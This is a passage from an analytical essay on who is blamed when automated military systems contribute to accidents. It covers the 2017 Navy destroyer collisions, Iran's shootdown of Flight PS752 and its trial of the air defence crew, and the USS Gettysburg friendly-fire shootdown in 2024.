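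The condition of the equipment is disputed. The NTSB recorded only one malfunction, in a radar display that was switched off and played no part in the collision. Navy Times' *In the aftermath of the Fitzgerald collision, months of legal fury end* (2019) described a harsher internal Navy report, which found radar buttons covered with masking tape and navigation consoles in disrepair. Both descriptions could be accurate, since worn equipment can work badly without counting as a malfunction. The internal report also said that the bridge and Combs's team distrusted each other so much that Coppock did not communicate with them all watch.

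Fatigue probably explains much of what happened, but not all of it. The ACX Crystal's officer had had 12.5 hours of rest in the previous 24, and he also failed to track the approaching destroyer properly or turn in time. The destroyer was harder for him to recognise because it was not broadcasting its identity and position, as merchant ships do.

For about 20 minutes Coppock could have slowed, turned right or called Benson, so the collision was not a crumple-zone case like the Tornado shootdown. It raises the question of how much of the fault lay with the people who had sent her ship to sea in that condition.

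### The Navy's first reports and the NTSB's findings

The Navy's Seventh Fleet, in an early report on the Fitzgerald collision, faulted the seamanship of both ships and "flawed watch stander teamwork and inadequate leadership" on the destroyer, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Releases Initial Report on Fitzgerald Collision*. When the Navy released its findings on both collisions in November 2017, its head, Admiral John Richardson, said investigators had found "multiple failures by watch standers", according to the US Navy. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* lists five failures aboard the Fitzgerald, all by its leaders and watchkeepers, including failures to plan for safety and to use the available navigation tools.

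The Navy's reports also contained factual errors. The early one gave the Fitzgerald's course as 230 degrees, and the later one gave it as a steady 190 until the collision. Neither included the 10-degree turn that the NTSB judged critical.

The NTSB named the bridge team's failure to take early action as the probable cause of the Fitzgerald collision, with poor communication, Benson's planning and the Navy's ineffective oversight as contributing factors. For the McCain collision, the NTSB's summary page gives the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, and lists the crew's mistakes as contributing factors. The difference suggests that the NTSB does not always name organizational failures over the crew's actions as the probable cause.

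The official findings only partly support blaming the McCain's helm design. The NTSB found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely, but its statement of probable cause mentions the use of backup manual mode and not the screens. Singapore's investigators concentrated on people, citing a "series of missteps" by the McCain's crew and too little action by the tanker's, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. The NTSB was less critical of the tanker, because the McCain never radioed to say it had lost steering and the tanker's master could not reasonably have realised the danger in time.

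The Navy also looked beyond the two crews. Its Comprehensive Review of recent accidents, completed alongside the collision reports, criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes this criticism in *Machine Failing*, his study of software in military accidents, and points out that the Navy's report on the McCain treated the software as having performed flawlessly. Admiral Fogarty applied the same narrow test when he found that the Vincennes's Aegis system had "functioned as designed". In Ding's account, such accidents begin years earlier, when buyers and contractors write a system's requirements with little input from the people who will use it. He argues that the way the Navy acquired such systems set the crews up to make errors, not that the crews made none.

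### The helm nobody owned

In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on destroyers with the touch-screen system. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reported that crews had overwhelmingly asked for them in a survey after the collisions. The Navy planned the first installation for summer 2020. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the ships' construction and modernisation, said the Navy had made the helm "overly complex" and described it as a case of "just because you can doesn't mean you should".

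Galinis also explained that such a helm had reached the fleet because the Navy had no specification for the design of a ship's bridge, which gave shipbuilders, who wanted to use new technology, a large say in it. If no document set out what the helm had to do for the sailor using it, no designer clearly failed to meet a requirement. The helm is a good example of the "problem of many hands".

The Navy had also known about some of the helm's weaknesses. ProPublica's investigation, which gCaptain republished, reported that Navy investigators found nobody had clearly told crews about them. The Army had likewise left Patriot's known misclassification problem out of training before 2003. To reduce fatigue, the Navy recommended sleep-friendly watch schedules in 2013 but made them compulsory only after the two collisions.

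No designer, contractor or procurement official is known to have faced any penalty for the McCain's helm. The Navy removed Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, head of the Seventh Fleet, two days after the McCain collision. That was a serious penalty for an admiral at the end of his career, but no one above the ships' captains faced criminal charges.

### Charges, pleas and dismissals

The Navy first dealt with Benson as it had long dealt with captains after accidents. Two months after the collision the commander of the Pacific Fleet fired him and gave him a letter of reprimand, and Benson accepted full responsibility, according to ProPublica's *Blame Over Justice*. Five months later the Navy charged him with negligent homicide. Sanchez, the McCain's captain, faced the same charge.

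None of the homicide charges led to a conviction. Prosecutors withdrew Sanchez's under a plea agreement. In June 2018 the Navy dropped those against Benson, Combs and Lieutenant Irian Woodley, who had been on duty with Combs (USNI News, *Navy Drops Homicide Charges*, 2018). Benson and Combs still faced courts-martial for hazarding a vessel and for dereliction of duty resulting in death.

The table gives the outcomes for the officers and sailors named in the reports. The Navy's *Special and General Courts-Martial Results for May 2018* (2018) confirms the sentences of Coppock and Sanchez. Navy Times' *McCain second-in-command found guilty of dereliction charge* (2018) confirms the outcome for Sanchez's deputy, also named Sanchez (no relation is reported), and Associated Press (2018) confirms the petty officer's plea.

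| Person | Role | Outcome of the case | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cmdr Bryce Benson | Captain, Fitzgerald | All charges dropped by April 2019 | Fired and reprimanded in 2017; censured in 2019 |
| Lt Natalie Combs | Head of the combat information center, Fitzgerald | All charges dropped by April 2019 | Removed from her job and disciplined; censured in 2019 |
| Lt Irian Woodley | On duty with Combs, Fitzgerald | All criminal charges dropped in June 2018 | Referred to a board that could discharge him |
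| Lt (jg) Sarah Coppock | In charge of the bridge, Fitzgerald | Pleaded guilty to dereliction | Reprimand; two thirds of her pay for three months |
| Cmdr Alfredo Sanchez | Captain, McCain | Pleaded guilty to dereliction | Reprimand; $6,000 of pay; agreed to retire |
| Cmdr Jessie Sanchez | Second-in-command, McCain | Found guilty of dereliction at a disciplinary hearing | Removed from his post; reprimand |
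| Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler | Boatswain's mate, McCain | Pleaded guilty to dereliction | Not given in the report |

The helmsman and lee helmsman, who were at the McCain's controls, are not on the list of those charged. In most accounts of a moral crumple zone the operator takes the blame, but here it fell on the captain rather than on the two least powerful people involved.

The case against Benson failed partly because of what his superiors had said. Unlawful command influence occurs when senior officers use words or actions that could sway a court-martial or make the public doubt its fairness. In December 2018 the judge in Benson's case found that public remarks by Richardson and his deputy, Admiral Bill Moran, had created the appearance of it. ProPublica reported that the judge saw the remarks as part of a "coordinated message". The judge later disqualified Admiral Frank Caldwell,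 whom the Navy had chosen to oversee discipline for both collisions, because Caldwell had helped prosecutors develop evidence against Benson instead of staying neutral. According to Combs's lawyer, Caldwell had also overridden a hearing officer who recommended against charging her.

On 10 April 2019 Richardson dismissed the remaining charges, and the Secretary of the Navy, Richard Spencer, issued public letters of censure to Benson and Combs. The Navy told the dead sailors' families that legal reasons impeded the prosecution, while an official told Navy Times that the findings on command influence had not affected the decision. It is hard to see what other legal reasons there were. Benson had skipped a preliminary hearing to go straight to trial because, his lawyer said, he wanted the facts made public. The letters instead gave the Navy's version, with no trial in which to contest it. Stars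 and Stripes' *National Transportation Safety Board report echoes Navy's findings on Fitzgerald collision* later reported that neither officer was punished, but the US Navy's *SECNAV Issues Letters of Censure to Fitzgerald Officers* (2019) states that both had already lost their jobs and received non-judicial punishment (discipline without a trial).

### The captain's absolute accountability

Spencer wrote to Benson that as captain he was "singularly responsible for assessing and balancing risk". Benson's lawyer, Lieutenant Commander Justin Henderson, described the Navy's position as strict liability for everything that goes wrong at sea and called it untenable. There is a stronger case for the Navy's position than the one made in the failed prosecution.

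Nobody aboard a ship at sea can overrule its captain, who picks the watch, writes the standing orders and can slow the ship at any moment. Because sailors asleep below the waterline have no say in these decisions, it would be intolerable if the captain could escape blame by pointing to a poor manual. Holding captains responsible is also meant to prevent accidents. A captain who knows that a strange console or an exhausted crew will be no excuse has good reason to learn the console, rest the crew and tell superiors that the ship is not ready. If ignorance were an excuse, captains could protect themselves from blame by asking fewer questions. An inquiry that divides the fault among designers, trainers and budget committees may also end with nobody held responsible for the deaths. Captains accept these terms when they take command, whereas nobody had told the Patriot crews of 2003 that the Army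 was relying on them to catch the software's errors.

Both captains had made choices that contributed to the deaths. Several officers had advised Sanchez to put his most experienced team on the bridge at 05:00, before the ship entered the strait, but he scheduled them for an hour later. He told the court that he should have immediately ordered the stern compartment to take over the steering. The mother of a sailor who died said Sanchez had two minutes to sound the collision alarm and did not. Sanchez said, "I am ultimately responsible and stand accountable" (Stars and Stripes, *Former USS John S. McCain commander pleads guilty in plea deal*). Benson left a watch team he knew was inexperienced to cross busy shipping lanes at night, and the NTSB concluded that he should have put a more experienced officer with them.

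But applying the rule alone limits the inquiry to the ship. Sanchez's lawyer, Commander Stuart Kirkby, said the experienced team was not on the bridge because Sanchez had wanted to let his sailors sleep. The McCain had about 300 sailors instead of 339, and they were working more than the Navy's standard of 13 hours a day. Sanchez had to choose between tired sailors and a weaker watch because of a shortage he had not caused. Benson had a little more control, since he approved his ship's final schedule, but he had planned it with his squadron's staff ashore, and the NTSB found such schedules to be normal for destroyers based in Japan. A captain can report that a ship is not ready, but the rule works only if somebody ashore is willing to keep the ship in port.

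Punishing captains does not repair the equipment either. When the McCain entered the strait, every captain in the fleet knew what had happened to the Fitzgerald nine weeks earlier, but knowing about that collision did not help Sanchez understand how his console transferred steering. The physical throttles and compulsory sleep schedules addressed causes that courts-martial could not fix.

Absolute accountability also need not mean a ruined career, let alone a criminal record. Captain Michael Junge, a Navy officer who studied captains removed from command, counted 318 between 1945 and 2015 who recovered from accidents or problems that would now end a career. Junge (2018) gives the example of Michael Mullen, whose ship hit a buoy in 1975 and who later became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By Junge's count, Sanchez was one of only three captains in two decades to face a court-martial,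 and the only one whose case did not involve personal misconduct. Junge was arguing for leniency and chose his examples accordingly, and few of them involved as many deaths as the 2017 collisions. Still, they help separate removal from command and criminal punishment, which the Navy combined after 2017. The Navy can remove a captain who has lost sailors without finding him guilty, because command is a position of trust, but convicting him of homicide requires proof that he was personally at fault. His defence can then point to the designers, trainers and schedulers whom absolute accountability leaves out.

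## Flight PS752 and Iran's prosecution of its air defence crew

On 8 January 2020 an air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran attributed the shootdown to a chain of errors at the unit, and in April 2023 a military court sentenced the unit's commander to 13 years in prison, a far heavier penalty than any reported in the American cases. Much less of the evidence is public than in those cases, so it is harder to tell how much of the blame he deserved.

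Iran was expecting an American attack that morning. Five days earlier, a US strike in Iraq had killed General Qasem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful commanders, and overnight Iran had fired ballistic missiles at Iraqi bases that housed US troops. Its air defences were on highest alert. The air defence crew had a Tor-M1, a Russian-made system that carries its radar and short-range missiles on one vehicle. Flight PS752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off at 06:12 local time, about an hour late.

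For three days Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit the aircraft and blamed an engine fire. When the armed forces admitted the shootdown on 11 January, an early statement claimed the airliner had seemed to head towards a sensitive military site. Suspicion therefore fell first on the airliner's dead crew, as it had on the Tornado's crew in 2003. Iran's own civil aviation authority disputed the claim because the aircraft had kept to its normal route. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, head of the Guards' Aerospace Force, agreed that the airliner had made no mistake. He accepted "full responsibility" on behalf of his force but said a missile operator had acted independently and made a "bad decision".

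### Iran's chain of errors

The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) describes four errors. The times below are local and accurate to about three seconds.

1. **Alignment.** The unit had moved, which changed the direction its vehicle faced, and someone made a mistake in resetting the system's north. Everything on the operator's screen then appeared 107 degrees clockwise of its true direction.
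2. **Communication.** The operator detected the airliner at 06:13:56. At 06:14:21 he tried to report it to the air defence coordination centre, but the message did not get through.
3. **Identification.** He judged the target to be a threat.
4. **Authorisation.** At 06:14:41, with no reply from the centre, he fired. The procedures forbade an operator to fire if he could not reach the centre and had no order.

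The first missile exploded near the aircraft 18 seconds after launch. The radar stayed locked on, and the target kept to its path, so the operator fired again 30 seconds after the first shot. The airliner caught fire and hit the ground at 06:18. Iran's final report of March 2021 kept this explanation but put the misalignment at 105 degrees, according to Human Rights Watch.

The table shows what the misalignment did to the picture in front of the operator.

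| | True value | On the operator's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the aircraft from the unit | 143° (southeast) | 250° (west-southwest) |
| Heading of the aircraft | 309° (northwest) | 52° (northeast) |

An airliner climbing away from Tehran's international airport therefore appeared to be approaching the capital from the direction of Iraq, from which the crew expected an attack. The aircraft's actual and apparent directions differ by exactly 107 degrees and its actual and apparent headings by 103, which is close enough to fit a single rotation.

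A 107-degree misalignment rotates the whole picture but leaves each object's distance, height and speed unchanged. The airliner was climbing at about 510 kilometres an hour, whereas a Tomahawk, the best-known American cruise missile, flies near the ground at close to 900. The misalignment therefore explains why the operator was suspicious better than why he mistook a Boeing for a missile.

Some facts count in his favour. The airliner was flying roughly towards him, only 14 degrees off a straight line to the unit, which would have worried him even on a correct display. He had 45 seconds between detecting the target and firing, and spent part of that time trying to call the centre. The airliner's transponder identified it to civil controllers, but the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran did not publicly establish whether the Tor's crew could see the signal. It also did not mention any alarm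 that could have warned them that their north alignment was wrong.

### The centre that had cleared the flight

The coordination centre that the operator could not reach already knew about PS752. At 04:00 that morning the military had told civil controllers that no flight could start its engines without the air defence network's approval. At about 05:54, 20 minutes before the launch, the controllers passed on the airliner's request and the centre approved it. The investigators' account does not mention any message from the centre to the unit about the departure.

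A similar gap contributed to the deaths of the Black Hawk crews in 1994, when one part of the operation knew about the helicopters but the fighter pilots did not. In Iran, the safeguard worked only if the unit could contact the centre or, failing that, the operator obeyed the rule not to fire.

In their final report, as quoted by Aviation Safety Network, Iran's investigators attributed the failure of these protections to an "unanticipated error in threat identifications". The word "unanticipated" is hard to accept because, according to their own factual report, the military introduced the approval procedure partly to avoid targeting civil flights by mistake. Somebody had therefore foreseen this kind of error at least two hours before it happened.

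### What Canada accepted and rejected

Two Canadian bodies assessed Iran's explanation of the downing, which killed 55 Canadian citizens and 30 permanent residents of Canada. *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021) gives the view of the Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and does not assign blame. The board thought Iran's account of a misaligned radar and an unauthorised launch was plausible, but Iran had given no evidence for it. Iran had not explained how the radar became misaligned, how well trained the operator was, why he could not reach the centre, or who was supervising units in the field. Iran's investigators had treated military activity as outside the scope of an air safety inquiry, and the board disagreed.

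The Canadian government also appointed a forensic team under Jeff Yaworski, a former deputy director of the country's intelligence service. The team worked for eight months with access to classified information. The Government of Canada's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* supports much of Iran's account of the operator. The team judged that he had probably failed to align the system or to notice the error, and that a misalignment of 105 degrees would have made the airliner seem to come from the southwest. CJME reported that the team also found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown.

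The team looked beyond the operator for an explanation. It said that the unit's immediate commanders should have noticed such a large misalignment, and that a properly used Tor in good condition lets its operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner. It concluded that military command and control over the unit had failed, and that the shootdown would not have happened otherwise.

Iran's timeline partly supports that conclusion. If the operator's call had gone through, he would have reached the people who had approved the flight. But radio links sometimes fail without anyone being negligent. The rule against firing without an order existed for that situation, so a failure of command does not by itself clear the operator who fired.

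Whether someone should have spotted the misalignment depends partly on how long it lasted. The forensic team estimated that the unit had six hours to notice it after deploying. Iran says the unit last moved at 04:54, which would leave only about 80 minutes. Either way, there may have been clues. According to Fox and Van Themsche, eight other aircraft left Tehran between Iran's missile strike and the shootdown. Any that the misaligned radar picked up would also have appeared in the wrong place, so an attentive crew or a supervisor comparing radars could have noticed the error.

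Canada was not a neutral judge. When the forensic report came out, the Prime Minister called Iran's civil and military authorities "fully responsible" and cited their recklessness and incompetence. The forensic findings are more specific and more cautious than that statement, but outsiders cannot check the classified material behind them. The Canadian government acknowledged that gaps remained and that only Iran had full access to the evidence and witnesses.

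### The trial and the sentences

On 16 April 2023 the Tehran Military Court sentenced ten members of the armed forces. According to Human Rights Watch, the commander of the Tor-M1 received 13 years, of which 10 are enforceable, and the other nine received one to three years. Sinaiee (2023), in *Downed Airliner Trial In Iran Adds Insult To Injury*, reported sentences of one to two years for the nine and wrote that the commander's 10 years would include time already served. The authorities did not name any of the ten.

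The Iranian news agency IMNA published the judiciary's explanation in *Iran's Supreme Court condemns ten military personnel to prison*. Despite that headline, the ruling was preliminary and the defendants had 20 days to appeal, so the sentences were not necessarily final. The article describes the commander's conduct but does not give the legal names of the offences. According to the article, he "mistook" the airliner for a cruise missile and fired at it twice against the control centre's orders, because he did not understand the situation and wrongly believed the target was hostile. He is apparently the "operator" of the earlier reports.

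The judiciary's version may conflict with that of the investigators, who wrote that the operator's message had failed and that he fired without hearing back. If the judiciary meant that the centre had ordered him not to fire, then communications and the command system were working, and he defied a direct order. If it meant only that he broke standing orders, the two versions agree, and someone else may have been accountable for the failed link. The first reading would justify a much harsher sentence and reflect better on his superiors.

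According to IMNA, the nine other defendants worked at an Army air defence station, not in the Guards' Tor unit. Their convictions suggest that the court found fault beyond the vehicle that fired, perhaps in the failure to respond to the operator's call. IMNA did not report what each of them had done wrong.

### The families' objection

The judiciary presented the trial as thorough. It had lasted more than three years and 20 hearings, and 55 of the 117 plaintiffs had spoken in court. But the Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims, cited by Sinaiee, said that more than 70 complainants withdrew before the verdict and denied that the court was competent to try the case. Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities had never given the families any details of the judicial investigation. Officials had also harassed relatives, interfered with burials and pressed families to accept the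 status of "martyr" for their dead.

The families mainly objected that the court had tried the wrong people. Beheshteh Rezapour, whose daughter died, asked where the commanders were in the case. Mehrdad Zarei, whose son died, named the officials he held responsible, including the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, the commander of the Guards, Hossein Salami, and Hajizadeh.

There are good reasons to include the officials who kept the airspace open among those blamed. They knew that Iran had just attacked American forces and might face retaliation. They rerouted some flights away from the west, where they expected an attack to come from, and required military approval for each departure, so they had plainly considered the danger to airliners. But they did not close the airspace, and they published no warning to airlines until after the shootdown. Closing the airport until the alert ended would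 have saved everyone on PS752, whatever mistakes the unit then made. The officials also had hours to decide, while the operator had 45 seconds and was relying on false information.

Iran was not unusual in leaving its airspace open. Fox and Van Themsche recalled that the Dutch Safety Board concluded after the 2014 shootdown of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine that states with an armed conflict on their territory do not restrict their airspace on their own initiative. That makes Iran's decision look less like a peculiar disregard for life. But its officials also had a well-known precedent, in which a missile fired from a war zone had killed everyone on an airliner.

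Some relatives also believe that the shooting was deliberate. Rezapour spoke of "those who issued the order". The Canadian forensic team found no evidence of a plan, and Iran says there was no order. The objection about the airspace does not depend on this belief and is stronger without it.

### Iran's reply

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, responded to the criticism by insisting that Iran had met all its obligations under its own laws and the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. He said the families would receive compensation, which IMNA put at $150,000 per victim.

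The reply has some legal basis. Annex 13 of the convention gives the lead in an accident investigation to the state where the accident happened, even if its own forces caused it, and keeps such investigations separate from questions of blame. The Iranian investigators defended that separation well in their factual report. They argued that people who fear punishment hide what they know, and that removing the individuals at fault leaves in place the conditions that led to their mistakes, so others will repeat them. Elish would agree with the second point.

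In Iran, the separation of the safety investigation from the prosecution meant that no public process examined the commanders. The safety investigators left out military decisions as beyond their remit, and the court that could have examined them disclosed little. According to SpaceWar, the final safety report ran to more than 145 pages but gave two paragraphs to causes and contributing factors. The investigators wrote that the military had made a recurrence improbable, but they did not specify the measures, so outsiders could not check this.

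The rules on who investigates a shootdown are due to change. Radio Farda's *پیگیری خانوادههای جانباختگان پرواز ۷۵۲ به اصلاح مقررات هوایی بینالمللی انجامید* reported that the families' association had announced an amendment to Annex 13 that addresses conflicts of interest in these cases. The amendment's suggested options include handing the investigation to another state, and it will bind governments from November 2028. A foreign investigator would have less reason to protect Iranian commanders, but would still need the Iranian military to hand over its records.

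Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have meanwhile pursued Iran as a state. They rejected both the trial and the verdicts, saying the whole process lacked impartiality and transparency. In January 2024 they brought a complaint to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, according to Европейская правда's *Украина, Канада, Британия и Швеция внесли новый документ* (2026). The Council confirmed in March 2025 that it could hear the dispute, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice. The four states filed their joint answer on 27 March 2026. The appeal concerns only the Council's jurisdiction, so it will not settle whether the operator's errors happened as Iran described them. The states hold that the Iranian government must answer for the shootdown no matter who fired. In *Flight PS752* (2026), the British foreign ministry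 (FCDO) complained that Iran still refused full legal responsibility although it had admitted that the Guards shot the aircraft down.

### Protecting a chain of command

Elish's crumple zone protects a technology, but nobody in Iran seems to have been defending the Tor. It was a foreign product, and the official explanation begins with its misaligned radar. Patriot's software had labelled the Tornado a missile, but by Iran's account the Tor's operator classified the airliner himself. The case does raise the design question of why the system could run with its north more than 100 degrees off, apparently without warning anyone.

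Blaming the unit was more useful to the officers above it and to the officials responsible for the airspace. Starting an investigation with a soldier's mistake in aligning a radar leaves out the earlier decisions to keep airliners flying and to put air defence units on high alert beside their routes. Hajizadeh accepted full responsibility on television, but the court convicted a vehicle's commander and the staff of a station. The vehicle's commander was a scapegoat if he took more than his share of the blame, but nobody outside Iran can establish whether he did.

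On the available evidence, he deserved some blame, because he twice broke a rule written for the situation he was in. How much he deserved depends on facts that Iran has not disclosed, and each error in the official account could count against him or against others.

| Error | He deserves more of the blame if | Others deserve more of the blame if |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | he reset the system's north himself and skipped a check | another soldier did it, or the crew had never practised it |
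| Communication | he used the equipment wrongly or gave up too early | the link was faulty and his superiors knew |
| Identification | height and speed were clear on his screen | the equipment was in poor condition, or his training had covered only missiles |
| Launch | the centre told him to hold fire | his superiors had pressed crews to fire quickly that night |

The US Navy disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air 655 in 1988, but it published enough information for others to dispute its conclusions. Iran imposed ten prison sentences over PS752 and released too little information to show whether they were deserved.

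## Friendly fire in the Red Sea in 2024 and over Kuwait in 2026

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook US fighters returning to their carrier for enemy missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed another. The US Navy published a heavily redacted, 152-page investigation a year later. The loss of three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 is much less documented. It differs from the air defence cases because a pilot reportedly fired the missiles. All eight people aboard the four lost aircraft survived.

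### The Gettysburg's night

The Gettysburg was part of the strike group of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which was fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group attacking ships in the Red Sea. The cruiser had Aegis, the same combat system as the Vincennes, and its captain, Justin Hodges, was in charge of air and missile defence for the group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reconstructed the night from the Navy's report. Times below are Greenwich time.

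The Truman launched strikes on Yemen at about 17:00. The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning them, and the carrier's air wing had not obtained full approval for its air defence plan or sent it to every unit. From about 18:00 until just after 21:00, the strike group was without Link 16, the radio network its ships and aircraft use to share position data. The Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans had expected, so commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. Hodges told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to raise concerns.

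When the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and sailors on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and it restored full coverage only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. Two returning F/A-18F Super Hornets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew came to believe they were anti-ship missiles. The press accounts do not make clear whether software or a sailor first identified them as missiles.

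The Gettysburg fired two missiles between 23:25 and 23:26. The two men in the first jet assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone until one of the missiles turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet lit the afterburners and saw the other missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. AP reported that the ship had stopped the second missile, which would mean somebody aboard had recognised the mistake in time, but the aircrew's description does not suggest this.

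The strike group's lawyer was the first person on the Truman's side to notice the error, after seeing friendly symbols on what was supposed to be an enemy missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have halted the engagement, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. A faster order could hardly have saved the first jet. The delay was most dangerous for a third Super Hornet, which the Gettysburg had targeted but did not fire on.

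### Broken equipment that the crew trusted

Link 16 had been failing on the Gettysburg for weeks, and the ship's IFF was worse. Sailors described IFF replies that were out of date, replies that did not match the radar tracks, and encrypted replies that did not appear on their screens at all. The strike group had done little about these faults, and nobody had properly reported them up the chain of command. The sailors on duty that night did not know the IFF was not working. Investigators attributed part of the error to "expectation and false belief" that both systems were sound.

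That belief greatly changed how much a missing signal should have counted. A missile never sends a friendly reply. If IFF fails to show a friendly aircraft only once in 100 times, a track without a reply is 100 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friend, before the crew considers how common each is. If IFF fails half the time, it is only twice as likely. Link 16 provides a second check because friendly aircraft use it to report their positions. When both signals are missing, the evidence favours a missile by 10,000 to one if each system fails once in 100 times, but by only four to one if each fails half the time. These rates are illustrative and assume that the two systems fail independently. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an officer has good reason to fire if they think the equipment works and to wait if they know it is broken.

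The crew also had little practice with the rest of the group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group, and had rejoined the Truman in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. Before that, the group had held a two-day exercise at sea, but one of its officials told investigators that this was too short to try a procedure, find that it did not work and try another.

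Fatigue is harder to establish. The clearest evidence of strain is in three other reports on mishaps involving the Truman, which the Navy released together with the Gettysburg report. AP quoted sailors on the carrier, which collided with a merchant ship in February 2025, describing "a culture of 'just get it done'". On the night of the shootdown the group had been defending itself for several hours, which would have been tiring, but the accounts of the Gettysburg investigation give far more weight to equipment, training and communication.

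### A wrong decision "on the information available"

Investigators overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, from another strike group, concluded that "the decision to shoot was wrong" given all the information available to the captain. The captain had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025), but action at several levels could have prevented it.

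The word "available" matters in this finding because the captain evidently did not believe that he was firing at his own side's aircraft, so the investigators were judging him on what he should have known. They wrote that he had been able to understand and reduce the equipment faults and the crew's lack of proficiency. Their argument has some force. He was responsible for the whole group's air defence, Link 16 had been down for three hours that evening, and his own call to his superiors shows he knew that commanders had changed the jets' tasks. Each of these was a reason to doubt that the picture on his screens was complete.

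However, the same investigators found that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. A captain can order his crew to check the IFF more often, but he does not write the software or choose how many weeks his ship spends away from the carrier. His subordinates did not know that the IFF was failing that night, so they could not have told him. He therefore meets the knowledge condition only in its weaker form, that he should have known. The finding is a fair basis for criticism, and perhaps for removing a captain from command, but a weak one for anything harsher.

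Reporters disagreed about whom the report mainly blamed. Breaking Defense wrote that investigators had blamed the commanding officer most heavily, but had also found fault throughout the chain of command, including over-reliance on the ship's technology. AP wrote that the report had largely faulted the sailors in the combat information center for poor training and relying too much on technology. The report's redactions make it hard to tell which account is right.

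The Navy's summary was narrower than either. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors: too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (sailors speaking up when they see a superior going wrong) and a lack of cohesion across the group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, so anyone who read only the summary would have thought the failure was entirely human. Yet on the same day a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and had turned up across the fleet. The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting defects in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives.

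### Who was disciplined

The Navy removed the names and any punishments from the published report. A senior officer told reporters that "accountability actions were taken across all the operators involved in this" but that he felt no obligation to publish the results.

Hodges left command of the *Gettysburg* in January 2025 after almost two years. Navy officials said that he was leaving on schedule and under regular circumstances, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025). Some accounts give the impression that he was fired, such as the Air Force Times report that he "was relieved from his post in January 2025", but the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses "relieved" for the ordinary handover between captains. When the Navy dismissed the Truman's captain after the collision in February, it publicly cited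 a loss of confidence in his ability to command. Hodges may still have received a private reprimand or lost a promotion, but there is no public evidence of either.

The most senior officer to accept fault in public was Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa. In his endorsement of the report, he wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the strike group from its equipment and its lack of practice. The accounts of the report mention no penalty for him or for anyone who designed, tested or bought the faulty software. Navy officials praised the contractors for correcting it quickly.

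The secrecy did harm within the Navy. Before the report came out, a third party posted the shot-down pilot's account of his ejection on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat and there "seemed to be a lack of accountability". They belonged to the same service as the people who had made the mistake, but like the families of PS752's passengers, they could not see whether anyone had been held accountable.

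### What changed after Patriot, and what did not

The Navy found that Hodges, the Gettysburg's captain, was wrong to fire, whereas the British board and US Central Command both found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had followed its rules. The harsher judgement of Hodges is partly justified, because he was in charge of a whole group's defences and the Patriot crew ran a single isolated battery. The Navy was also quicker to clear the airmen. It judged that the first crew had been right to eject and that the second would have been justified in doing so, whereas rumours had at first blamed the Tornado's crew.

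Wikoff's admission is another change, since no general is known to have written anything similar about Patriot. The software repairs seem to have been faster and broader than those to Patriot, which still produced friendly fire in tests in 2006.

The main causes, though, are familiar. As with Patriot's false tracks, the people who needed to know about the faults did not hear of them, although this time the faults were on the crew's own ship. The cruiser's failing data link left gaps in its picture of the sky, much as the lack of a data link had for the battery that shot down the Tornado. Twenty years after the Defense Science Board complained about neglected IFF problems, the Navy paid to fix a fleet-wide IFF fault after a cruiser shot down one of its jets.

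Both inquiries also criticised crews for trusting their equipment too much. That criticism is less convincing for the Gettysburg, because nobody had told its crew about the faults that would have given them reason to trust the equipment less. The captain had a little more reason for doubt than his sailors, so the idea of a moral crumple zone fits them better than him. How well it fits depends on the punishments, which the Navy has kept secret.

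### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

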